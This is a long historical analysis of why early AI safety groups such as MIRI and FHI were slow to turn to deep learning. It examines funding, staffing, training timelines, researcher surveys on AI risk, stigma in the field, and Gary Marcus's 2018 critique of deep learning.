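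MIRI's 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy counts against the idea that donors forced it toward deep learning, because MIRI received the money while still devoted to theory. The foundation renewed its support early, with $3.75 million over three years, the largest grant MIRI had received. At $1.25 million a year, this was not far below the sum the foundation had earlier declined to give. The main reason for the renewal was an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's theoretical work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The foundation's other advisers still left it sceptical on balance, but it now planned to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

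Donors' preferences had a larger effect on who else entered the field. The foundation's staff and advisers believed that safety research would work best close to the most advanced machine learning, and from 2017 its grants to Montreal, Berkeley and Stanford paid people who already knew how to do machine learning research. Before 2015 the field's few large donors had mostly supported groups that approached the danger through philosophy and mathematics. They may have funded that approach partly because they, like the researchers, pictured AI as a utility maximizer. If so, the apparent shortage of money for neural network research was partly an indirect result of theoretical framing. The size of this effect can't be measured from lists of grants, because they rarely include rejected proposals and never include research that nobody thought to propose.

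## Who the early researchers were and where they worked

The early safety groups employed hardly anyone who knew how to train neural networks, so money alone could not have produced research on them. If the groups wanted to run experiments but could not find the staff, this shortage would explain much of their delay in turning to deep learning. But they could also have lacked such staff because they had already chosen to work on mathematics. The groups were small enough that the order of events can be checked almost person by person.

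### MIRI's researchers

In a public question session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) listed its recent research hires. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant in 2015. Including Yudkowsky, that makes seven researchers, the same number as in Farquhar's count for AI Impacts, though not necessarily the same people. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) introduces Critch as the fifth fellow, a count that leaves out Soares, who was running the institute by then.

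MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) gives most details of their training, and MIRI's *Our Team* gives Soares's earlier job. The last column shows how MIRI (2016) divided its staff between agent foundations and its new machine learning agenda.

| Researcher | Joined | Training or earlier work | Earlier contact with machine learning | Work planned in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2000 (founder) | Self-taught | None recorded | Research and writing |
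| Fallenstein | 2014 | MIRI's own workshops | None recorded | Agent foundations |
| Soares | 2014 | Software engineer at Google | None recorded | Research and writing |
| LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics | Applied it at a technology company | Machine learning agenda |
| Taylor | 2015 | Master's in computer science | Studied it at Stanford | Machine learning agenda |
| Critch | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics | Doctoral research on the algebra of its models | Machine learning agenda |
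| Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics | None recorded | Agent foundations |

Three of the seven had doctorates in mathematics, and three had some background in machine learning. That is more machine learning than Open Philanthropy's complaint about MIRI's inexperience might suggest, but the complaint was about practical experience, and Critch's background was not very practical. *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (2016) lists a mathematics doctorate in 2013 and a job as an algorithmic stock trader before MIRI.

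At least four of the seven had published in or near machine learning by the middle of 2016, if the field is defined generously. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists a paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor on how a program should learn to make predictions if it finds out the right answers only after long delays. They filed it under machine learning. Taylor and Fallenstein also wrote a paper with Jan Leike for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where machine learning researchers often publish. Both papers consist of definitions and proofs, and neither involved training a neural network.

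### FHI's researchers

FHI's staff worked on a wider range of subjects, and most did no technical AI work. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years the director had only three salaried researchers, and much of their work was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI became a main subject after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew too large for it. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

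Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, whose compilers tried to include every research fellow, lists twelve who joined from 2011 to 2016. Going by the work it describes, three of them, or a quarter, worked on technical AI safety (Armstrong, Dewey and Owain Evans). Five worked on ethics, decision-making or effective altruism, two on the effects of technology, one on risks in the insurance industry, and one on biological threats. Half of the twelve were philosophers. The list is incomplete, since it omits the engineer Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011 according to Sandberg, but adding a few names would not change these proportions much.

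FHI had nine researchers in April 2014, according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of FHI's daily business, told Beckstead, a fellow there, that Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers faced fairly substantial constraints on their choice of topics, because more than 80% of FHI's money came from two large projects with their own subjects.

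These constraints limited what some researchers could study. A fellow whose salary came from an insurance company's project on systemic risk, for example, could not just decide to study image classifiers. But the two people with almost complete freedom both worked on AI, and they chose to work on strategy and theory.

At the end of 2016, the companies still had few safety staff. Farquhar estimated three to four full-time equivalents at DeepMind and roughly 0.5 to 1.5 each at OpenAI and Google Brain, where two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. With MIRI's seven, the total was 11 to 14, at least half of them at MIRI. This total excludes academics with grants.

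### Which came first, the mathematicians or the mathematics?

MIRI's research programme turned to mathematics before all six hires in the table. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates this turn to 2013.

MIRI then recruited from among people who had already tried that kind of research. Of the seven who accepted research posts in 2014 and 2015, at least five had worked on MIRI's problems before it hired them. MIRI (2014) said that Fallenstein had attended four of its workshops and that Soares had worked through much of its list of recommended courses in time for the December 2013 workshop. It invited others who wanted a job to apply for a workshop. Garrabrant had stood out at its 2015 summer programme, and Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months. Another mathematician, Mihály Bárász, accepted a post in 2015 but put off starting. He had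 attended the earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on how programs might cooperate by proving facts about each other.

This is a sensible way to staff a programme in mathematical logic, since people show what they can do before anyone pays them. It also filters out most people whose main talent is getting networks to train. In the October 2016 session, Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem, break off a part and formalize it mathematically. Taylor was leading the machine learning agenda by then, so older colleagues were not the only ones with this preference.

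FHI does not seem to have felt a shortage of machine learning researchers either. When Beckstead asked what it would do with more money, the answer included hiring in new areas: synthetic biology, the history of science and technology, and the social study of science. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that FHI was limited more by money than by talent at the time. About a year and a half earlier, it had advertised a post and found four highly qualified applicants, but could pay for only one. He thought finding talent would become harder if FHI suddenly received £2 million, but that a more systematic search would easily solve the problem.

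Job adverts from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, an undated advert posted by Daniel, required a degree in a subject such as mathematics, computer science or statistics, and called expertise in machine learning "desirable but not required". In December 2015, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* sought a solid understanding of current research, including the development of machine learning. By then FHI had funding for a new centre on AI strategy, and hiring criteria in the field were changing.

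The founders' education does little to explain the choice of theory. In a short biography, Bostrom lists computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence beside philosophy, physics and logic. Sandberg's doctorate was on neural network models of memory. He joined FHI in 2006 and worked on human enhancement, copying brains into software and catastrophic risk. FHI therefore had someone who understood neural networks six years before AlexNet, although neuroscientists' models differ a good deal from those that engineers train to label photographs.

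There is also good evidence that the staff changed the programme. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch, the three MIRI researchers with some background in machine learning, arrived between March and September 2015. MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016, and all three took it up. Fallenstein and Garrabrant, who had no recorded background in machine learning, stayed with agent foundations. In the October session, Soares called the new agenda a natural consequence of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy.

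This is close to what the skills explanation predicts. New people arrived, the institute kept its general view of the danger, and part of the work moved toward machine learning. With only five people, the pattern could be chance, and it could reflect their interests as much as their abilities. But it suggests that different recruits in 2013 would have produced a somewhat different research plan in 2014.

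MIRI's later hiring complicates the explanation that it lacked people with machine learning experience. Two more people, Bárász and Abram Demski, were due to join, both to work on agent foundations, and MIRI hoped that the next couple of hires after them would work on machine learning. In March 2017, MIRI (2017) announced two new fellows from Google. One of them, Sam Eisenstat, had worked there on the automatic construction of deep learning models, but at MIRI studied the foundations of reasoning and decision theory. Whether Eisenstat chose theory or MIRI chose Eisenstat because of an interest in theory, lack of skill was not the obstacle.

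### People who changed direction

Some theorists quickly learned to work with neural networks. In September 2016 MIRI gave Christiano's affiliation as Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science. Nine months later, he was the lead author of the paper on learning Atari games from human choices. Leike, a co-author of that paper, had made a similar move. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) describes him as a research associate who had just presented the joint paper with Taylor and Fallenstein. At the same conference he won a prize for a paper on Thompson sampling, a method of choosing actions under uncertainty. That paper proved a result about what happens in the very long run, which did not require training a neural network.

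A good theorist could therefore become productive in deep learning in about a year. But Christiano and Leike did so while working with OpenAI and DeepMind, where colleagues already knew how to run large experiments. A mathematician at MIRI would have had two or three people to ask, none of whom had spent years training networks. Christiano and Leike's example probably understates how hard it was to retrain in an isolated nonprofit.

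The reasons others did not try are harder to establish. Soares and Christiano are useful to compare because both had written theoretical papers connected with MIRI. Soares said in October 2016 that they both saw their disagreement about the need for a principled theory as one of the central reasons they worked on different projects. That disagreement has little to do with who could program a network. But researchers may not be the best judges of their own motives, and few people would volunteer that they avoided a subject because they were not good at it.

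Evans joined FHI in 2015, and in July 2017 he and three co-authors released *Trial without Error*. They had a person watch a program learning to play Atari games and block its disastrous moves, then trained a second program to take over the blocking. Bostrom was still the director, and the institute had not given up its view of superintelligence. One suitable researcher with outside collaborators was enough to start experiments on deep learning within about two years.

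Armstrong took a middle course by doing theoretical work on reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind was using for its games. He and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind worked out how people could repeatedly interrupt certain learning programs without the programs learning from the interruptions. A count of neural network papers would therefore exaggerate the division between people who retrained and people who did not.

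### What a university could have provided

Two graduate students, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, developed AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Working in a university group gave them advantages that a small nonprofit would struggle to copy. A supervisor who has trained many networks can tell a student which failures are ordinary and which are interesting. Other students nearby can explain why a program crashes or fails to learn. Conferences set deadlines, and their reviewers reject work that nobody outside the group can follow.

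A doctoral programme also provides a steady flow of new researchers. A professor who takes two students a year for five-year doctorates has ten at a time, more than MIRI's research staff in 2016. Some graduates become professors and take students of their own.

MIRI had substitutes for some of this. It found recruits through workshops, and its researchers learned from one another. But its lack of publishing routines was a problem. Soares thought one of MIRI's mistakes in 2016 was spending too much time writing up results and research proposals, and MIRI was giving priority to candidates who could write well and quickly. Experienced supervisors and regular conference deadlines would have helped with the writing.

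FHI, Bostrom's institute, was at a university, but it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which was a poor base for deep learning research. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on some of its appointment panels. Sandberg writes that researchers in the early years felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognize, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills. FHI began to fund doctoral students only in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million that year, but much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

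The missing training and funding for new AI safety researchers arrived over about five years. MIRI's workshops and its 2015 summer programme came first, but they taught mathematics and attracted people who liked it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016, was the first large centre where a student could pursue a doctorate on AI safety within a leading computer science department, although much of its early theory still assumed a maximizing agent. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates both Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety to 2018. That year, FHI also started a two-year programme for young researchers, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into the field, which MIRI expected to take each person three to six months.

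*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 70 technical safety organizations with their founding dates, shows how late university groups appeared. Of the 16 university research groups on the list, excluding FHI and a student club, 10 date from 2020 or later. The real number is probably higher, because the list dates Jacob Steinhardt's group and David Krueger's group at Cambridge to 2016, when both men were still students at other universities. A commenter who does technical safety research in academia objects that the list misses many people who work on safety without using the label. The list is therefore a poor measure of how many academics did relevant work, but a reasonable guide to when a student could find a professor who openly supervised the subject.

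### How long training takes

*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. A student who read it that autumn could apply for a doctorate in December, start in autumn 2015 and finish in 2020. The lag also ended that year, so the time needed to train researchers looks like a nearly complete explanation.

The match depends on the type of researcher. In the table below, a theorist takes a year to retrain, and a doctoral student takes two years to produce a first paper and five to graduate.

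| Person | Starts | First papers | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety researcher who reacts to AlexNet | Early 2013 | 2014 | Early 2014 |
| Student who reacts to AlexNet | Autumn 2013 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Student who reacts to *Superintelligence* | Autumn 2015 | 2017 | 2020 |
| Student who reacts to the opening of the Berkeley centre | Autumn 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |

Training explains about one year of the lag for people already in the field, who could have been running experiments before MIRI published its technical agenda in December 2014. For new students, it explains about three years if they are counted from their first papers, or six if they are counted from graduation.

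First papers are the better measure, because students do much of the research in machine learning. Steinhardt and Christiano were both doctoral students when they helped write *Concrete Problems*, and students did most of the work on AlexNet. By that measure, readers of Bostrom's book should have been publishing on neural networks by 2017, so the remaining three years of the lag need another explanation.

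Training time probably contributed most to the lag by limiting the supply of supervisors. A field that has to train its own professors will grow slowly at first, whatever its members believe about utility maximizers. Krueger started a group at Cambridge in 2021, eight years after beginning graduate study at Montreal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Stuart Russell's doctoral students at Berkeley, opened a group at MIT the same year.

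But the length of a doctorate cannot explain why nobody built a centre like Berkeley's until eleven years after FHI opened in 2005. If such a centre had opened in 2005 and taken students in 2006, the first of them would have graduated in 2011, just before AlexNet. They would not necessarily have studied neural networks, which were out of fashion, but they would have had the programming skills and academic contacts to change direction quickly. Lack of money, the low standing of AI safety among computer scientists, and the founders' belief that the urgent work was philosophical could all have contributed to the delay.

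The surge after 2020 is also too sudden to come only from new graduates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that the number of organizations and staff grew slowly until about 2020 and rapidly afterwards. For the early years, the founding dates are more informative than the staff curve, which relies on a single staff estimate for each organization (30 for DeepMind, for example, where Farquhar had counted three or four people in 2016). Students who started in 2015 were graduating at about the right time, but many of the most prominent new groups had experienced founders. Dario Amodei and others from OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center the same year. Amodei and Christiano had both been doing safety research on neural networks since 2017 at the latest.

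## How mainstream researchers regarded AI risk

Deep learning researchers had the training that the safety groups lacked, but hardly any of them worked on safety before 2016. One explanation is that talk of human extinction sounded foolish to their colleagues. A graduate student who expected ridicule or worse job prospects had good reason to work on something else. There is plenty of evidence of ridicule from these years, but much less evidence that anyone lost a job or a publication because of it.

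### What prominent researchers said in public

In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, Andrew Ng compared preventing evil AI with fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and one of the best-known people in deep learning. He thought either problem might become pressing in hundreds of years, but evil AI was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

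Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as if an intelligent computer had to have its own goals. Naam (2015) quotes him in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, thought the question was so remote that it belonged in science fiction. But he also said that people should think about even a very unlikely AI uprising and design precautions, much as bioethics panels were set up before genetic engineering was widely used.

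Stuart Russell took the opposite side. He had spoken publicly about losing control of AI since a conference panel in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark about the danger. He compared AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their job, and expected control to become just as central to AI. Russell was an established AI researcher who had co-written the field's standard textbook. The safety groups most needed the skills of deep learning researchers, but Krueger recalls that those in Montreal dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning.

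Russell and Ng disagreed less about the facts than headlines suggested. Neither thought dangerous AI was close, and Ng could accept that somebody might study it. They mainly disagreed about whether the long timeline was a reason to wait.

### What machine learning researchers said in confidence

Remarks to journalists come from a few famous people, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field more broadly. The team invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey was confidential, and respondents were paid. Three of the five people behind it worked at FHI, which had an obvious interest in the answers, but their invitation left out the topic to reduce self-selection by people with strong views.

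"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and an even chance within 45. Other respondents were asked a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their forecast reached an even chance only after 122 years. The gap is so large that the exact dates deserve little trust, but both forecasts put the even-chance date beyond the end of most respondents' careers.

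Respondents also estimated the long-run effect of such machines on humanity, giving median probabilities of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, 10% for a bad one, 25% for a good one and 20% for an extremely good one. When Grace and colleagues asked about research on minimizing AI's risks, 48% wanted society to give it higher priority and 12% wanted it given lower priority. These answers suggest that the field did not privately consider the subject ridiculous.

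The answers about Russell's argument are more useful for explaining the lag. Respondents read an excerpt and rated the importance of the problem it described. About 70% considered the problem at least moderately important, including 5% who placed it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. This is close to Ng's position that the problem may be real but is not worth a researcher's time yet. Someone who believed this would have stayed out of safety research even if nobody had ridiculed it.

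The survey is weaker evidence about senior researchers, who decide whom to hire and which papers to accept. On average, respondents had 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, while nonrespondents had 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations. Grace and colleagues regard these differences as small, and found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected human-level AI. They do not report whether senior researchers were more dismissive of safety research.

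### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016, two months before Grace and colleagues began their survey, Etzioni conducted a poll to challenge the survey figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Those figures came from a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom had sent to four groups of experts. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. Their sample was open to fair criticism. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most cited AI authors, as Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Another 72 had attended a conference on AGI, whose participants had already chosen to work on human-level AI.

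Etzioni's poll went to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll's only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

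Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him among the unworried. He and Dafoe observed that the same results would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Müller and Bostrom's survey did ask about harm, and more than half of the respondents from the most-cited list gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That group had only 29 people, so more than half could mean as few as 15 researchers.

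Dafoe and Russell were right that an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive is not an estimate of how dangerous it will be, and Bostrom had explicitly denied that his argument needed a breakthrough to be near. Dafoe also co-authored the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which included the question that Etzioni left out. Etzioni's poll is still good evidence that senior AI researchers thought superintelligence was distant, which helps explain why so few of them felt any urgency.

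The exchange also included ridicule. Etzioni, a senior scientist, had presented his results in a technology magazine, where he quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Within weeks, Etzioni apologized to Bostrom by email and repeated the apology in print.

### Why dismissal and concern could coexist

A researcher could tell a journalist that killer robots were nonsense and still give a 5% chance of catastrophe in a confidential survey without contradiction, because the journalist was usually asking about the present and the survey covered machines that might arrive decades later. Researchers are also often both very hopeful and seriously worried. When Grace repeated the survey in 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

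Some researchers may also have hidden their worries. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field had to take the issue very seriously. If each of them kept quiet because the others seemed scornful, the profession would have looked more dismissive than it was. The surveys can't show how common this was, because nobody asked respondents what they thought their colleagues believed.

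For most people, though, indifference explains the answers at least as well as concealment. A third of the respondents in 2016 had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI might arrive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the figure did not come from large numbers of committed worriers answering the survey. But it also means that many people who answered 5% had barely considered the question before the survey, so they had not been suppressing a worry.

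In a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016. But the share who wanted society to prioritize safety research much more rose from 12% in 2016 to about a third by 2022. The surge of safety work on neural networks therefore did not require the typical researcher to think the danger had grown. More researchers had come to think that safety research should be done now, and by then they had language models to study.

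O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. They received 4,260 usable replies to almost 100,000 invitations, a response rate of about 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation. A researcher's main worry probably affects their choice of field more than a 5% estimate of extinction risk does, so answers to the open question may better explain why few researchers changed field.

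Opinion seems to have moved again since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result would have been very surprising in 2016, but it is weak evidence of how researchers felt during the lag.

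### A student in Montreal

Krueger's 2026 memoir is the most detailed account of holding these views inside a deep learning group. When he joined Yoshua Bengio's group in 2013, he kept fairly quiet about them at first because he was not sure how people would react. Over drinks, another student asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

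The argument spread to the whole group after *Superintelligence* came out. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought the worries came from reading too much science fiction. He sent the group's mailing list a radio interview in which he had played down the danger, and an article criticizing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger immediately replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

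Krueger remembers that at first virtually everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. By about 2016 most people were polite, but they changed the subject in a way that made him feel like a cult member. Bengio had meanwhile moved from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing, and he later became one of the most prominent advocates of action on the risk. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement, initiated by Krueger, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts still disagreed widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun, who put the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put it at 99%.

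Krueger wrote the memoir more than ten years after these events, as a campaigner who had turned out to be early, so he may remember the contrast as sharper than it was. The email he quotes from the time is better evidence, and it is more hopeful than the rest of the account. He told the group that the study of risks from very advanced AI was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. The thread is also ambiguous evidence of stigma, because a professor who wrote 11 messages arguing with a master's student disagreed with him but did not ignore or exclude him.

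### What did it cost?

If stigma kept researchers away from AI risk, we would expect it to have harmed the careers of some who worked on it anyway. The clearest evidence would be a conference that rejected a paper because it concerned extinction, or a department that refused to hire someone who worked on the subject. Neither Krueger's memoir nor the exchange with Etzioni contains such a case. The best documented rejection of unfashionable work is still the rejection of LeCun's neural network paper.

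Several careers suggest that the professional harm from taking AI risk seriously was bearable. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger helped establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute after getting his Cambridge post. Shane Legg wrote openly about the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral dissertation and later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $500 million. Even Etzioni co-wrote a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, as the forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* points out.

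These people all succeeded, so they are a poor sample. A student who gave up the idea after one embarrassing evening would leave no record, and hiring committees rarely explain their decisions. The lack of documented cases is some evidence against heavy professional penalties, but almost none against ordinary embarrassment, which can influence a 23-year-old's choice of topic without anyone intending it.

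Researchers could also avoid embarrassment by describing their work differently. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggest four reasons:

- Existential safety involves so many present and future people that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue.
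- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of their own work.
- Most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and authors tend to explain it through these because they are more concrete.
- The public first met the idea as science fiction, and sensational press coverage then put some academics off.

Only the last reason is about stigma, and Critch and Krueger limit it to "some academics". The third could innocently explain why papers do not mention extinction, but it would also have given an excuse to anyone who preferred not to mention it. Krueger suspected something similar in his email to Bengio's group. He thought the research priorities published with the open letter lacked urgency, probably deliberately, to win wider support. People in the field still describe a gap between public and private statements. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*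 (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

If many researchers hid their motives in this way before 2016, safety researchers turned to deep learning somewhat earlier than it appears, because work on neural network reliability by people privately worried about extinction would not have counted as safety research. But Krueger knew of only one other person who had entered AI mainly because of that worry, so there were probably few such researchers.

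The 2016 survey gives a rough estimate of how many potential recruits the field was missing. If the 8% of respondents who thought Russell's problem more valuable than other work were representative of the 1,634 authors, about 137 people at two conferences held this view. MIRI and the three companies had only 11 to 14 technical safety researchers between them at the end of that year. Stigma could have kept many of the others away, but so could a shortage of paid posts or attachment to a topic they already knew. Answering a survey question also takes much less commitment than changing career. The 8% represents no more than 30 respondents, because Grace and colleagues put each question to only some of the sample.

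Stigma may also have influenced the 63% who thought the work less valuable. Students learn partly from their teachers what is worth studying, and those whose professors joke about killer robots may sincerely come to believe that the subject can wait. In a survey, that belief would appear as a judgement about priorities. But some sceptics had clearly thought about the question for themselves. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, and he went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 but for the wrong reasons, because the people who warned about later models had the better argument.

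### Whom did it keep out?

Stigma plausibly explains why machine learning researchers avoided safety, but it explains much less well why safety researchers avoided machine learning. Anyone employed at MIRI in 2014 had already accepted whatever embarrassment came with worrying about extinction in public. Switching from logic to neural networks would not have added to it, and might have reduced it, since a sceptical professor would more easily respect a working experiment than a theorem about idealized agents.

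Stigma is more likely to have had indirect effects. A safety researcher whom deep learning groups regarded as a crank would have found it harder to get advice, co-authors or a doctoral place. Krueger had access to all of these, having said little about his views until he was inside the group. MIRI's researchers could not have kept quiet in the same way, because their views were on their employer's website. Stigma could therefore have worsened the shortage of machine learning skills, but it cannot explain why MIRI preferred recruits with a taste for theory.

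Stigma explains the timing about as well as the other explanations do. Around 2015 and 2016, a series of conferences and joint papers made the subject more respectable, mockery gave way to politeness, and machine learning researchers began to join. But the field also grew while some ridicule continued. Safety research on neural networks had been growing fast for about three years when Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, described the White House press secretary struggling not to laugh at a question about AI killing everyone, and asked why so many AI researchers still dismissed the danger.

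### The safety side's own style

The safety community was partly responsible for this distance. Burden writes that much of the early discussion took place in online communities and dedicated research centres, and Critch and Krueger note that much of the writing was still informal or non-technical in 2020. A deep learning researcher who wanted to check the argument in 2013 would have found blog posts and philosophy papers rather than work in the journals and conferences that the field used to judge quality. Krueger complains that his colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" instead of answering it. This was a poor rebuttal, but a predictable one from people who settle most disagreements by running experiments.

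The worst of the publicity did not come from safety researchers. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research explained that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to start early because the research would take decades. They worried about the side effects of a machine pursuing its goal, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, and rejected the idea that a machine would "wake up" and decide to kill people. Their article reached far fewer people than Elon Musk's remark, two months earlier, that developing AI was like summoning a demon.

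A more conventional style would have helped only up to a point. Russell had the right job and publications, but deep learning researchers still discounted him because he came from an older branch of AI. He was also asking them to worry about something unfamiliar. Dafoe and Russell locate the risk in an "optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which is essentially a utility maximizer. In 2015 most deep learning researchers were training networks to label pictures or transcribe speech, and nothing in their daily work resembled one. The framing explanation holds that this theoretical picture kept safety researchers away from neural networks. The same picture may also have caused some of the scorn that kept deep learning researchers out of safety.

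## What could reasonably be believed about deep learning before 2019

Safety researchers may have neglected neural networks because they doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI. Many experts shared that doubt in the 2010s. The doubt looks mistaken now, but it could explain the lag if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time and strong enough to justify doing almost no work on deep learning.

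### The technical case against deep learning

The most systematic critique was *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had been testing neural networks since the 1990s, listed ten problems with deep learning. The most important concern data, transfer, brittleness and reasoning.

People can learn a concept from a single definition. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can immediately work out whether they have one. Deep learning had no way to learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

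Networks also did badly at applying what they had learned to new situations. DeepMind's Atari program appeared to have learned that the best way to win Breakout, a game about knocking down a wall with a ball, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor to that program on slightly altered versions of the game. The successor failed when they changed the height of the player's paddle or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such programs had no concept of a wall or a paddle.

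Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that language systems were brittle. They tested 16 systems that answered questions about a short passage, and adding distracting sentences to the passage cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on reasoning questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and knew of nobody who had tried using it to answer them.

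Marcus traced many of these failures to neural networks breaking down on cases far from their training examples. In a small experiment from 1997, he trained simple networks to copy a binary number from input to output. All the training numbers were even, so their last binary digit was always 0. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network returned 14, which is 1110. It had learned to copy numbers like those it had seen, but not numbers in general. Marcus argued that the much larger networks of 2018 still had this weakness.

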